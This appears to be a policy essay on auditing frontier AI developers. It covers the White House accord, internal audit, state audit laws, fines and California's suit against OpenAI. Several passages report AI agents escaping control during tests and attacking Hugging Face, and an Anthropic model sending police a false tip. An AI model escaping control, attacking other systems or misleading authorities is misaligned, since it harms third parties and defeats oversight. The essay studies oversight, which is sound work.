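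Rowstron tried the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The outside party asked whether the code did what the paper described and whether it produced the paper's results. When Rowstron paired the code with the wrong papers, the system answered no to both questions every time. With the right papers it mostly answered yes, and the few surprising answers looked correct when Rowstron examined them. It had also found that an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions that the code did not yet contain. A compliance auditor looks for the same kind of gap between a framework and a company's practice.

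The system was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was production quality. Between the two rounds, 18 of the 63 answers to such questions changed, although the code was the same. A verdict on what is "reasonably necessary" could be just as unstable, and the person receiving it would see only a one-word answer.

The prototype was also less private than the full design because Rowstron simulated the secure hardware and used an outside company's model, which received parts of the files. An overseer also shouldn't assume that an AI auditor has erased what it read. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) measured what commercial AI agents had stored about their users by examining the memory that the agents display and asking them general and specific questions. An overseer could question an AI auditor in the same way after a session, or use hardware that can't retain anything.

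A verdict without an explanation would not satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires the auditor to explain any material deviation. Officials also could not use it to judge how serious a breach was. Rowstron's system keeps a full record of the auditor's reasoning, but encrypts it so that only the owner of the files can open it. A regulator could ask to hold a second key and use it only if a verdict led to a dispute.

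An AI auditor could be most useful where secrecy would otherwise prevent outside checks. If a developer won't publish the laboratory exercise that its model failed, the auditor could read the exercise and report whether it included the steps that biologists consider hardest. To judge how far to trust that report, the overseer could first give the auditor a few exercises that lack those steps and see whether it notices.

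## How outside checks depend on internal safety work

An outside auditor, whether a person or a program, works mostly with evidence that the developer's own staff produced. There was evidence that the biological tests were late only because the company's staff ran them, logged the runs and recorded who could use the model. Without these records, even an auditor with full access would have had no dates to compare.

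### Who does what inside a developer

Well-run companies in risky industries usually separate four jobs. Some teams build and run the safeguards, and another team checks that the safeguards work. Internal auditors examine both, and report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. The board can order the chief executive to fix the problems the auditors find. Banks call the first three jobs the "three lines of defence".

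The jobs are separate because people tend to overlook their own mistakes, and because a manager who wants to release a model can pressure anyone who works for them. An outside auditor needs something different from each group.

| Group | Its part in the biological tests | What an outside auditor takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that run the safeguards | Run the tests and open accounts on the new model | Test logs, access logs and signed results |
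| Checking team | Compares the test dates with the access dates every week | Its list of exceptions, and what managers did about each one |
| Internal audit | Examines whether the weekly comparison works and who can bypass it | Its reports and working papers |
| Board committee | Reads the reports and orders repairs | Minutes, and evidence that the repairs happened |

The auditor can also compare the groups' records with one another. If the access logs show 400 accounts opened before the tests finished, but the checking team's list for that month is empty, both the checking team and the people who opened the accounts have failed.

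Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 did not commit the company to internal audits at all.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), NVIDIA (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

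The accord asks each company for four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
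2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This is close to the arrangement at a bank, except that the second layer seems to combine the checking team with internal audit. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, but no layer requires them to be separate from the people who check the safeguards every day. A company could apparently satisfy the second layer with one team that reports to the head of research, who may be the person most eager to release the model.

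The accord set no dates. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took up the matter in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

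| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene the independent board committee to review compliance |

The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI. The board meeting is the least firm commitment, since the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold it by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

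Under these deadlines, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could then point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but if it helps write them, it will later have to judge its own advice. The board committee might meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be hardly any compliance to review.

No date is set for finishing an audit under the accord. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, so it may have to finalize its advice on how the government should handle AI without seeing a completed audit.

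It is also unclear what the auditor should examine. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the December statement describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models than checking the company. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor.

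Each company hires its own auditor, and under the four layers the auditor's report goes to the board but not to a regulator or the public. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as calling the accord "a start". American listed companies have had a stricter rule for financial audits since 2002. A committee of independent directors must appoint the outside auditor and set its pay, so that the managers under audit don't choose who examines them. The signatories could adopt that rule without waiting for a law.

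### Relying on the developer's controls

An outside auditor can't repeat all of a developer's safety tests, for reasons given in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier model developers. To repeat a test exactly, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and scoring rules, and a great deal of time and computing power. Some of this may be too sensitive to share. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so even an exact repetition can give a different score.

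Assessors therefore more commonly repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They can also review a test's design, for example to see whether a biology exam measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. Or they can examine how the developer reasoned from the results to its decision to release the model.

For everything else, the auditor has to rely on the developer. In financial auditing, *reliance* means first testing whether a company's own checks work. If they do, the auditor accepts most of their results and re-examines a sample.

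Suppose a framework requires biological tests to finish before more than 50 engineers use a new model. The company's access system enforces this by blocking a fifty-first account until a scientist has signed the test results. Over a year, 40 model versions go into wider use. The company has the signed results, along with records of the computing used in each training run, the tests, every account opened, and every time an administrator overrode the system.

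An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **List the models independently.** The auditor builds this list from the computing records, because a model that nobody registered with the safety team would be missing from the safety team's own list.
2. **Follow one model from training to wide use.** This shows whether the access system really blocks the fifty-first account, and who can override it.
3. **Compare the dates for all 40 models.** Sampling would save very little work here and could miss a lot. If two of the 40 broke the rule, a random sample of ten would miss both 56% of the time.
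4. **Sample the expensive part.** The auditor picks perhaps five models, including any that scored near a threshold, and asks a biologist to grade some of the answers again.

If the dates are in the wrong order, the auditor's next question is how the company responded.

| What the auditor finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The tests were late. The checking team noticed within two days, and managers closed the accounts. | The company broke its rule, but its controls caught the mistake. The auditor can probably go on relying on them. |
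| The tests were late, and nobody noticed. | The controls don't work. The auditor must check far more by hand, including rules that have nothing to do with biology. |
| The checking team objected, and a senior manager overruled it. | The checking team did its job. The problem is the manager, and the board needs to hear about it. |
| Nobody recorded when the tests finished. | The auditor can't tell whether the company complied, and shouldn't count the missing date as a pass. |

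In each of the first three cases, the engineers may have had the model three weeks early. The auditor can tell only from the internal records whether the company made a mistake and corrected it or has a rule that its managers ignore.

Checking a random sample can miss rare failures, which matters more for AI than for financial accounts. Suppose engineers make 3,000 requests a year for access to model weights, and a manager must approve each one. If an auditor examines 60 approvals at random and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the approvals were faulty, but that could still mean nearly 150 faulty approvals. A financial auditor can often accept that error rate because a few wrong invoices rarely change a company's total profit much, whereas one wrong approval could let a thief copy the weights. When a single failure could be disastrous and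 the records are digital, the auditor should check every case.

Some outside reviews rely on information from the company without testing its controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions, and didn't inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. This kind of review can expose a bad argument, but METR would have had little chance of finding out if an answer was wrong because an Anthropic employee had misunderstood a monitoring system.

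The Forum concludes that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them. Its report doesn't cover assessments of regulatory compliance, but the conclusion applies to them too, because a yearly audit comes too late to stop a breach. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping outside assessment optional, and the report recommends it only "where appropriate". Internal processes can't replace outside assessment either, because a company that wants to hide a breach also controls the people who would have to report it.

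### A proposal for internal audit

Gomez and colleagues, who worked with the London organisation Arcadia Impact, want AI developers to adopt internal audit, which is already standard at listed companies and banks. Similarly, the EU's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, though signatories can choose who does the assessment.

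Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. For the rule about biological tests,

- a *model-level* audit would ask whether the tests bring out everything the model can do;
- a *system-level* audit would ask whether the access system blocks early users and logs every attempt; and
- a *governance-level* audit would ask who may grant an exception, and whether the board hears about it.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance-level audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but their findings can fail to match what happens on the servers. System-level audits fall between the two and can use methods that ordinary computer security auditors already know. The system and governance levels matter most for compliance with a framework.

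A developer can staff its internal audit with employees, an outside firm, or both. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a *chief audit executive* on the company's staff plans the audits and brings in specialists. Employees know the company and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Employees who come from the safety teams may also have to audit controls they recently designed, unless they first complete a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive information.

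In the mixed arrangement, the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive material, while the specialists work from answers that the audit executive has checked. This protects secrets but makes the specialists depend on one employee. If the board lets the chief executive decide that employee's bonus, the arrangement will lose much of its independence.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Most industries audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could be released between yearly audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and other things that change slowly, and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a quick review could have examined whether the agents' other test environments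 had the same flaw, without waiting for next year's audit plan. Software could check some controls continuously.

The proposal is based on auditing standards and experience in other industries. Gomez and colleagues did not test it at an AI company, and their ratings of cost and independence are reasoned judgements. They acknowledge that auditors may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

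A good internal audit team would make an outside audit cheaper and more thorough. If internal auditors have already tested the access system every quarter, the outside auditor can repeat a few of their checks and spend the time saved on harder questions. If the repeated checks give different results, the outside auditor has reason to doubt the rest of the internal team's results.

### Whether oversight gives internal warnings more weight

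People inside a developer often know about a problem long before outsiders do, but may not be able to get anyone to act on it. One argument for outside oversight is that it gives their findings more weight. An executive can put off a safety team's memo for months, but explaining the delay to an auditor who reports to the board is more awkward.

The best available AI example is OpenAI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives asked for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this account is right, OpenAI staff had already seen the danger. An outside auditor who asked for every unresolved security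 warning would have found theirs, and the executives would have had to justify going ahead.

This shows that internal warnings can have too little influence, but not that an auditor would have given them more. The executives might have satisfied the auditor with a prepared answer or a promise to fix the problem later.

In one case from finance, the support did arrive. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, discovered that the company had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which greatly inflated its reported profits. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone her work. She instead took her findings to the chair of the board's audit committee and to KPMG, which had just replaced Arthur Andersen as the outside auditor. Within weeks, WorldCom dismissed the chief financial officer and announced that it had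 misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion.

Arthur Andersen had approved those accounts, so the outside check had failed until an internal team did the work. But Cooper also needed people the chief financial officer couldn't dismiss. The accord's fourth layer could let a safety team at an AI company bypass its managers in the same way, provided that the team can report to the board committee directly rather than through the executives it is complaining about.

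Outside oversight seems to strengthen an internal safety team only if the outsider examines what the team found and has access to somebody who can overrule management. An evaluator who only tests the finished model meets neither condition and could weaken the team, because executives can point to a reassuring outside report when their own staff object.

### Whether oversight makes internal work worse

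Critics argue that outside oversight damages the safety work it depends on. They worry that staff will write less honestly, companies will aim to pass audits instead of reducing risk, and safety teams will lose time they need for testing.

AI safety staff have reasons to write less honestly because of audits, though there is no public evidence yet that they do. The emails from OpenAI ended up in a newspaper. Duball also reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in, and the plaintiffs' lawyers in such a case can demand internal messages. A cautious manager at any developer might respond by telling the safety team to raise concerns by telephone. An auditor would later find no written warnings and might conclude that nobody had been worried.

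Evidence from aviation suggests that who receives a report affects how freely people write it. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. The agency soon concluded that people would be more open with a body that couldn't take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports and remove the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although accidents are not covered. Pilots and others have since filed well over a million reports.

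An AI developer might promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports their own mistake, and an auditor could agree to quote internal warnings without names. Neither promise would stop a court from demanding the documents. Unlike a bank that shows its lawyers' advice to its examiners, a developer that shows such advice to a private auditor may lose the right to withhold it from others. The developer's lawyers therefore have a good reason to keep the most candid assessments out of the audit.

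However, less oversight would not necessarily produce franker records. Written warnings could still come out in lawsuits and newspaper investigations, and a company without auditors could discourage staff from writing them with less risk of being noticed. An auditor who interviews staff can at least ask what they decided not to write down.

The second worry, that an audit will turn into paperwork, has better support. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 hackers got in through a known software flaw it had failed to repair. A US Senate investigation later found that a 2015 internal audit had counted more than 8,500 overdue security repairs, and that Equifax had never done a follow-up audit to check whether they had been made.

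The accord's December deadlines could encourage the same habit. A company can form a team, hire an auditor, publish a roadmap and adopt minimum standards by the end of January without making any model safer. These may be sensible first steps, but an auditor should give far more weight to whether the access system blocks people from using a model before its tests finish than to whether a policy requires it to. One easy test is to have an engineer request early access without warning the administrators.

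The third worry is about time. Gomez and colleagues warn that more frequent audits, which bring more interviews, document requests and follow-up, can take people away from safety work and lead to "assurance fatigue". If one audit takes two weeks of each model tester's time, it uses about 4% of a 48-week working year, which seems reasonable. But the same testers may soon have to answer to an Illinois auditor, the auditor hired under the accord, the EU's AI Office, an embedded evaluator and their own internal auditors. If each of the five takes two weeks, the team loses more than a fifth of its year, and the audits may delay the biological tests that they are meant to check are finished on time.

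Most of the time staff spend on outside checks goes to answering the same questions repeatedly. A developer could have internal audit keep one set of test dates, access logs and exceptions for every overseer to use. The overseers should still draw their own samples and interview some staff privately. However, reading an access log takes no time from the testers, while interviewing 20 of them for two hours each takes 40 hours, a full week of work for one person.

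## Whether outside checks need the force of law

In late 2026, a developer can usually end outside checks if it decides they take up too much of its testers' time. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and OpenAI's pilots run for a few months on terms OpenAI accepted. The EU can already make a company answer questions, but the first compulsory audits are not due until 2028, in Illinois.

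The case for making such checks compulsory usually has five premises:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own conduct.
2. Competition gives them reasons to present that evidence favourably.
3. Outsiders with access can detect breaches.
4. A developer can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily.
5. The benefits of compulsory checks exceed the costs.

The first four could all be true and the conclusion still wrong, if the checks cost more than they are worth.

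### What developers know and what they tell

The first premise looks weaker than it did a year ago, because outsiders have learned a good deal without special access. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with what the company had published, and a newspaper obtained internal emails. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

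Outsiders mostly notice only the problems that reach them. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, while Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. On those figures, the public knew of about a third at most. OpenAI also had the records of its agents' early messages, whether or not anyone there had read them.

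Companies can respond to the second premise by pointing out that trust is worth money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the signing of the White House accord. Companies also sometimes disclose unflattering things, as when Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

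Customers can judge whether a model is useful, but they can't see whether its biological tests finished on time, so the market rewards a company for looking careful. The prospectus is also poor evidence that Anthropic discloses risks voluntarily, because American securities law makes a company liable if it misleads investors by leaving out serious risks. Anthropic might have written the same warning without that law.

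### Detection and access

Outsiders can detect some breaches, such as engineers using a model before its tests finish. The worst problems may be harder to see, such as a test that was too easy or a warning given only by telephone. An audit therefore doesn't establish that a company is safe, but this is a weak reason not to audit, since unaudited companies can have the same problems.

The state also needs people who understand what auditors tell it. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office presumably had too few people with these skills.

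The best argument for voluntary access is that it can go deeper than access required by law. METR's access at Anthropic is broader than anything an Illinois auditor can clearly demand, and a company that has to admit an inspector may hand over only what its lawyers say it must. OpenAI's conduct this year is consistent with that concern. In August it let three outside investigators read its agents' messages on its premises. When California sent subpoenas, according to the complaint, OpenAI returned little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesman, however, said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

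Even so, a state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating in August, the investigators could only have ended their work and reported what happened. A legal minimum also needn't replace deeper voluntary access. Anthropic could keep working with METR's team and also satisfy an Illinois auditor, while a company that had never invited an evaluator would have to admit one.

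### The cost of compulsion

The fifth premise is the hardest to settle. Suppose that audits, paperwork and staff time cost each of six developers $20 million a year, or $120 million altogether. The checks pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe by enough:

| Loss from the catastrophe | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12 percentage points |
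| $100 billion | 0.12 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.012 percentage points |

Much of the disagreement about compulsory oversight is over which row of the table to use. Someone who expects at worst an occasional billion-dollar accident can reasonably think the checks are a waste, while someone who takes a trillion-dollar catastrophe seriously will think them cheap. Nobody has measured how much an audit reduces either risk.

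Critics would add drawbacks that the table leaves out. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that states were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies" and that a poor national policy could harm competitiveness, security and small businesses. He works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute listed New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy and complained of "mountains of paperwork".

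This objection has more force against licensing than against audits. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government licence, based on an approved audit, for every frontier model. A slow licensing office could delay a useful model for months. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, because the auditor checks afterwards whether the company kept its promises. The premise therefore seems sound for yearly compliance audits of large companies, but much less certain for licences.

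### Who wants what

President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the accord and compared the document to a constitution. He has vowed not to "stifle" AI. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so he has a political interest in fast development.

The main strength of Trump's approach is its speed. The six companies agreed to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, and Congress has passed nothing. But the accord is only "morally binding", as Trump put it, and people close to it already disagree about what it achieved. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

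In the states, the case for a mandate has been more modest than its opponents suggest. After California's governor vetoed a broader bill, lawmakers wrote SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The committee reports that the legislature then cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Advocacy groups need victories to show their supporters, and politicians like to be seen acting. Attorney General Rob Bonta, an elected official, is also a sponsor of the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen the state's powers over the companies he investigates.

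State action also has some Republican support. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. After the July break-in, Iowa's Republican Attorney General, Brenna Bird, joined a coalition of states that considered OpenAI's products an "imminent risk".

OpenAI now supports compulsory audits. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that in June the company published a blueprint for a federal law that would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules, an approach it called "reverse federalism". In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act. This was the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require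 independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had obvious reasons to want this, since rivals would face the same audits and one federal law could spare it from answering to many states. The endorsement also came in the same month that Bonta opened his investigation.

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It is unclear whether the obligations in SB 53, which is already in force, would count as "new". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier, broader draft of the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law must override state laws to help at all, because a patchwork of rules is costly and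 confusing. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation.

The three state laws on frontier developers share most of their definitions, so for now their rules are fairly uniform. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) finds signs of agreement in state AI policies more generally. The similarity also weakens an argument for leaving the matter to the states, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as laboratories trying out different approaches. Apart from the Illinois audit, the three laws mostly take the same approach.

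Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has challenged a different disclosure law in court, arguing that California violates its right to free speech by requiring summaries of training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undo other transparency laws. Confidential inspections might survive such a ruling more easily than requirements to publish, since the company wouldn't have to tell the public anything.

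Other analysts doubt that the state laws will achieve much even if they survive. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, identifies the laws' main tools as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three depend heavily on the developer, which writes the framework and is the first to decide whether an incident counts. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits Illinois with "real, if modest, accountability", but calls for states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

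*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026), also published by AEI, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. That seems right for a hospital's diagnostic software, since a health regulator knows far more about patients than an AI company does. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype, so hospital and bank regulators would have had no reason to be watching.

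### Fines and the power to stop a model

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Who can seek or impose it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | None |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General | A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without registering |
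| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | State Attorney General | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | U.S. Attorney General; for ordinary violations, also state attorneys general who opt in | Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |

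In California, employees who sue over retaliation can recover their legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

The ASSURE Act's proposed power to halt training would matter because a model can do damage inside the company, as the July prototype helped to do, and a product recall would then come too late.

Emergency orders under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives could also stop training, but only if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

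- **By 4 March** the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
- **On 5 March** the Secretary serves a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- **By 15 March** the company can ask for a hearing.
- **By 14 April** the Secretary must decide on that request, if the company made it on the last day.
- **By 19 April** the Secretary must issue a final order, or the provisional one lapses.

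A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A company could thus lose the use of its best model for 45 days, during which a court could examine the order only on constitutional grounds. The official who decides is a political appointee, and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so a government might plausibly use the power against a company it dislikes. The bill offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and letting a federal court later overturn a final order that is arbitrary. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent improvised bans, but if the Secretary wrongly did nothing, the President couldn't use another law to step in on that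 ground.

### When compliance pays

A developer that cares only about money gains from complying when

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the fine and L is everything else the company would lose.

In the Illinois example, 400 engineers started using a new model three weeks before its biological tests finished. Suppose each engineer costs $20,000 a week and the model makes them 25% more productive. Making them wait would have cost

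400 × 3 × $20,000 × 25% = $6 million.

A first violation in Illinois carries a fine of at most $1 million, which alone would not deter Anthropic even if detection were certain. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The result is different under other laws. The table applies the largest possible fine under each law to the same 21 days of early use. For the EU, it assumes that the breach also violates the AI Act and that the company has $68 billion in yearly revenue, four times Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

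| Law or bill | Largest fine | Chance of detection at which the fine alone deters |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $21 million | 29% |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 0.3% |

Regulators seldom impose the largest fine, and the Commission would hardly fine a company $2 billion for a three-week delay in testing. But the daily penalty in the federal bill matters, because the total fine grows with the length of the breach.

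Under the state laws, deterrence has to come mainly from L, the company's losses besides the fine. If the chance of detection is 50%, the company in the example complies only if it expects those losses to exceed $11 million. A scandal could easily cost more than that. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a 0.1% fall in that valuation would be a loss of $1.4 billion. Customers might also leave, and victims might sue. A suspension could cost even more. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from one model, suspending it for 45 days would cost the company about $4 billion.

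Finishing tests three weeks late probably won't lower a company's valuation or lose it a customer. The fine is most of the penalty for small breaches like this, and the state fines are too small to deter them. Large scandals are expensive enough to deter without a fine. Small breaches still matter, because a company that ignores its own deadlines for years may eventually ignore an important one.

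Better detection can deter a company more than a larger fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million and L, the company's other losses if it is caught, is $14 million. Without an audit, the chance of detection is 10% and the expected loss is $1.5 million. Tripling the fine raises the expected loss only to $1.7 million. An audit that increases the chance of detection to 60% raises the expected loss to $9 million, and the company then saves money by waiting for the tests.

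The penalty for violating the audit duty is weak. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that refused to hire an auditor in the first year could save as much as it paid in fines. Refusing would still be an odd choice, because everyone would notice the missing report.

The formula also assumes that somebody at the company decides to break the rule. Many breaches happen because a team was in a hurry or a control stopped working. A larger fine won't fix a control that nobody knows is broken, but an auditor might discover the fault.

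### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, less than seven weeks after serving the company with an investigative subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

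The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and California cities and counties have used it against lead paint makers. The nuisance claim fits California Attorney General Bonta's argument in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

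SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or its opening pages, which set out the case. It could still play a part, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If the same promises were in its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. But that law's definition of an incident probably doesn't cover the July attack, and its main remedy is a capped fine. The general laws let Bonta ask for much more:

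- court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance;
- up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly; and
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If every misleading message to a customer counted, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual deceptive communications.

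OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since four days earlier four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents at more than one company, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But even if rivals have the same problem, OpenAI still has to answer the claim that it misled people about its own safeguards.

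The nonprofits' case also shows who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can ask for a court order if they have lost money or property, but they can't collect civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act would leave general laws like this one in place, so suits like Bonta's could probably continue even if Congress stopped states from writing new rules for developers.

By early December there was no report of a ruling in Bonta's case, and his claims remain allegations.

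### Suing after harm or checking before it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. Two of his considerations favour lawsuits. A company often knows more about its risks than a regulator does, so it may be better to let it choose its precautions and pay for the harm if they fail. Lawsuits also cost society nothing when no harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

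His other two considerations favour rules, and both apply strongly to frontier AI. A company can't pay damages beyond what it is worth, so a $1.4 trillion company has little more financial reason to prevent a $20 trillion catastrophe than a $2 trillion one. A company may also escape a lawsuit altogether. Hugging Face kept good records and spoke up, but many victims of an AI-assisted attack might never learn which model was involved.

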